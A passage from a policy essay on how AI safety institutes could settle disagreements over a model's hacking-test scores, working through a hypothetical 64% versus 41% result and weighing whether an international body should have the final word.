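No step needs the consent of both sides. If an institute refuses to hand over its logs, the final statement records the refusal. If the logs contain dangerous methods, the third institute can read them on the owner's premises. The members should name the third institute in the access agreement with the developer, because there will be no time to negotiate access during a dispute. If Britain is a party to the dispute, another member should take over as coordinator.

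For an unreleased model, the statements go to the same readers as the test reports, and to the public only after release. Urgent warnings can't wait for day 14. If the higher score would mean serious danger, governments should treat it as correct until the dispute is settled, much as Norway imposed its own ban before the Board ruled.

### Two hacking scores for one model

Suppose institutes A and B give the same unreleased model the same 100 hacking tasks, once each. A reports that the model solved 64% of them, and B reports 41%. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand comparisons, so something else probably differs. To find it, they compare their results task by task.

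| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The model succeeded for both | 38 |
| Only for A | 26 |
| Only for B | 3 |
| For neither | 33 |

The institutes begin with the 29 tasks on which their results differ. They read the logs for the 26 that the model completed only for A. In five, the model found the answer on the internet, which B had blocked. In nine, it refused to help B, which had left the safeguards on. In eight, it used up B's smaller computing budget. The other four differences have no obvious cause. The institutes also check A's 38 other successes for answers from the internet and find none, so A discounts only the five and lowers its score to 59%.

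For the rerun, they agree to block the internet, use A's budget and switch off the safeguards with the developer's help. A now gets 60% and B gets 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On day 8 they tell the developer and the home authority that the model can complete roughly 60% of the tasks without its safeguards.

B's original 41% is still useful. A government worried about theft of the model needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. A government deciding whether to let the public use it also needs to know how often the safeguards work, and B's nine refusals are evidence of that. The joint statement should give both figures and explain what each one measures.

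If the rerun had instead produced 61% for A and 44% for B, the third institute would run the tasks twice, once with each institute's software.

| Third institute's scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 61% with A's software, 44% with B's | The software differs in some way nobody has noticed |
| About 61% with both | B made a mistake in running the test |
| About 44% with both | A made a mistake in running the test |
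| Something else | The institutes may have had different versions of the model |

This is more useful than asking the third institute which score it believes. Two of three institutes can share a mistake, so a majority should not decide what a test found. If the cause is still unknown on day 14, the institutes publish both scores together, and neither should quote its own without the other's. Otherwise, the developer will quote the lower score and its critics will quote the higher one.

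Even after the institutes agree on the score, A's government may want to delay the release and B's may not. The procedure does not settle that disagreement. Each government can publish its decision and reasons, and both can cite the same result.

### Should anyone have the final word?

When a disagreement ends with two views, officials in countries without testers of their own must choose between them, and no one can overrule a home institute that is too easy on its developers. The Board's rulings against Ireland show that a shared body can push a home authority to be stricter than it wanted to be. The case for such a body is strongest for dangerous open models, because a country that rejects the risk can't protect itself by banning the model at home after another country has allowed its release.

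Some governments want a stronger institution. In September 2026 a group of leaders called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared incident reports, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries.

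Five of the Network's ten members were represented among the signatories of the September call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Britain, France and Japan were not, but they signed the Paris Declaration in November. The United States and South Korea appear on neither list. China had not signed the September call either, so an institution founded by the call's signatories would not include the United States or China, where most of the leading models originate.

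The leaders asked for an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds". They did not ask for it to have the final say in disagreements. The signatories in Paris were even vaguer, promising to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a more powerful institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the Network and later monitor whether countries followed agreed safeguards. Countries that did not would lose the right to import the most advanced chips. This penalty would give the agency leverage that the institutes lack, but it would depend on the governments that control chip exports, above all the American one. Belfield recognised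 that the plan would be much less compelling if AI progress came to depend less on computing power.

Sovereignty is the harder objection. Governments treat the most serious tests as matters of national security, and are unlikely to let foreigners decide whether a model is safe enough. Even in the EU, which has common courts, the European Banking Authority's rulings are not allowed to interfere with a country's control over its public finances. A large member can also disable a tribunal it dislikes. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

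Speed is also a problem, though a smaller one. The UN's 193 members discussed AI in Geneva in July 2026 and will next do so in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Belfield expected new institutions to take years or decades to build. But an existing body can act quickly if its founders allow it to, as the Board's two-week urgent procedure shows.

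For now, the members could let a seven-vote majority settle small procedural questions, such as who leads, who serves as the third institute and whether a deadline has passed. A member that loses such a vote gives up little, so it has little reason to leave. Members should not vote on test results, and each government should still make its own decisions about risk.

A reliable way to settle disputes about results would matter even more if states created the institution proposed in September. Suppose they agreed to meet whenever a model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks. A's first score of 64% would require a meeting and B's 41% would not, so the states wouldn't know whether to meet until someone found out why the scores differed.
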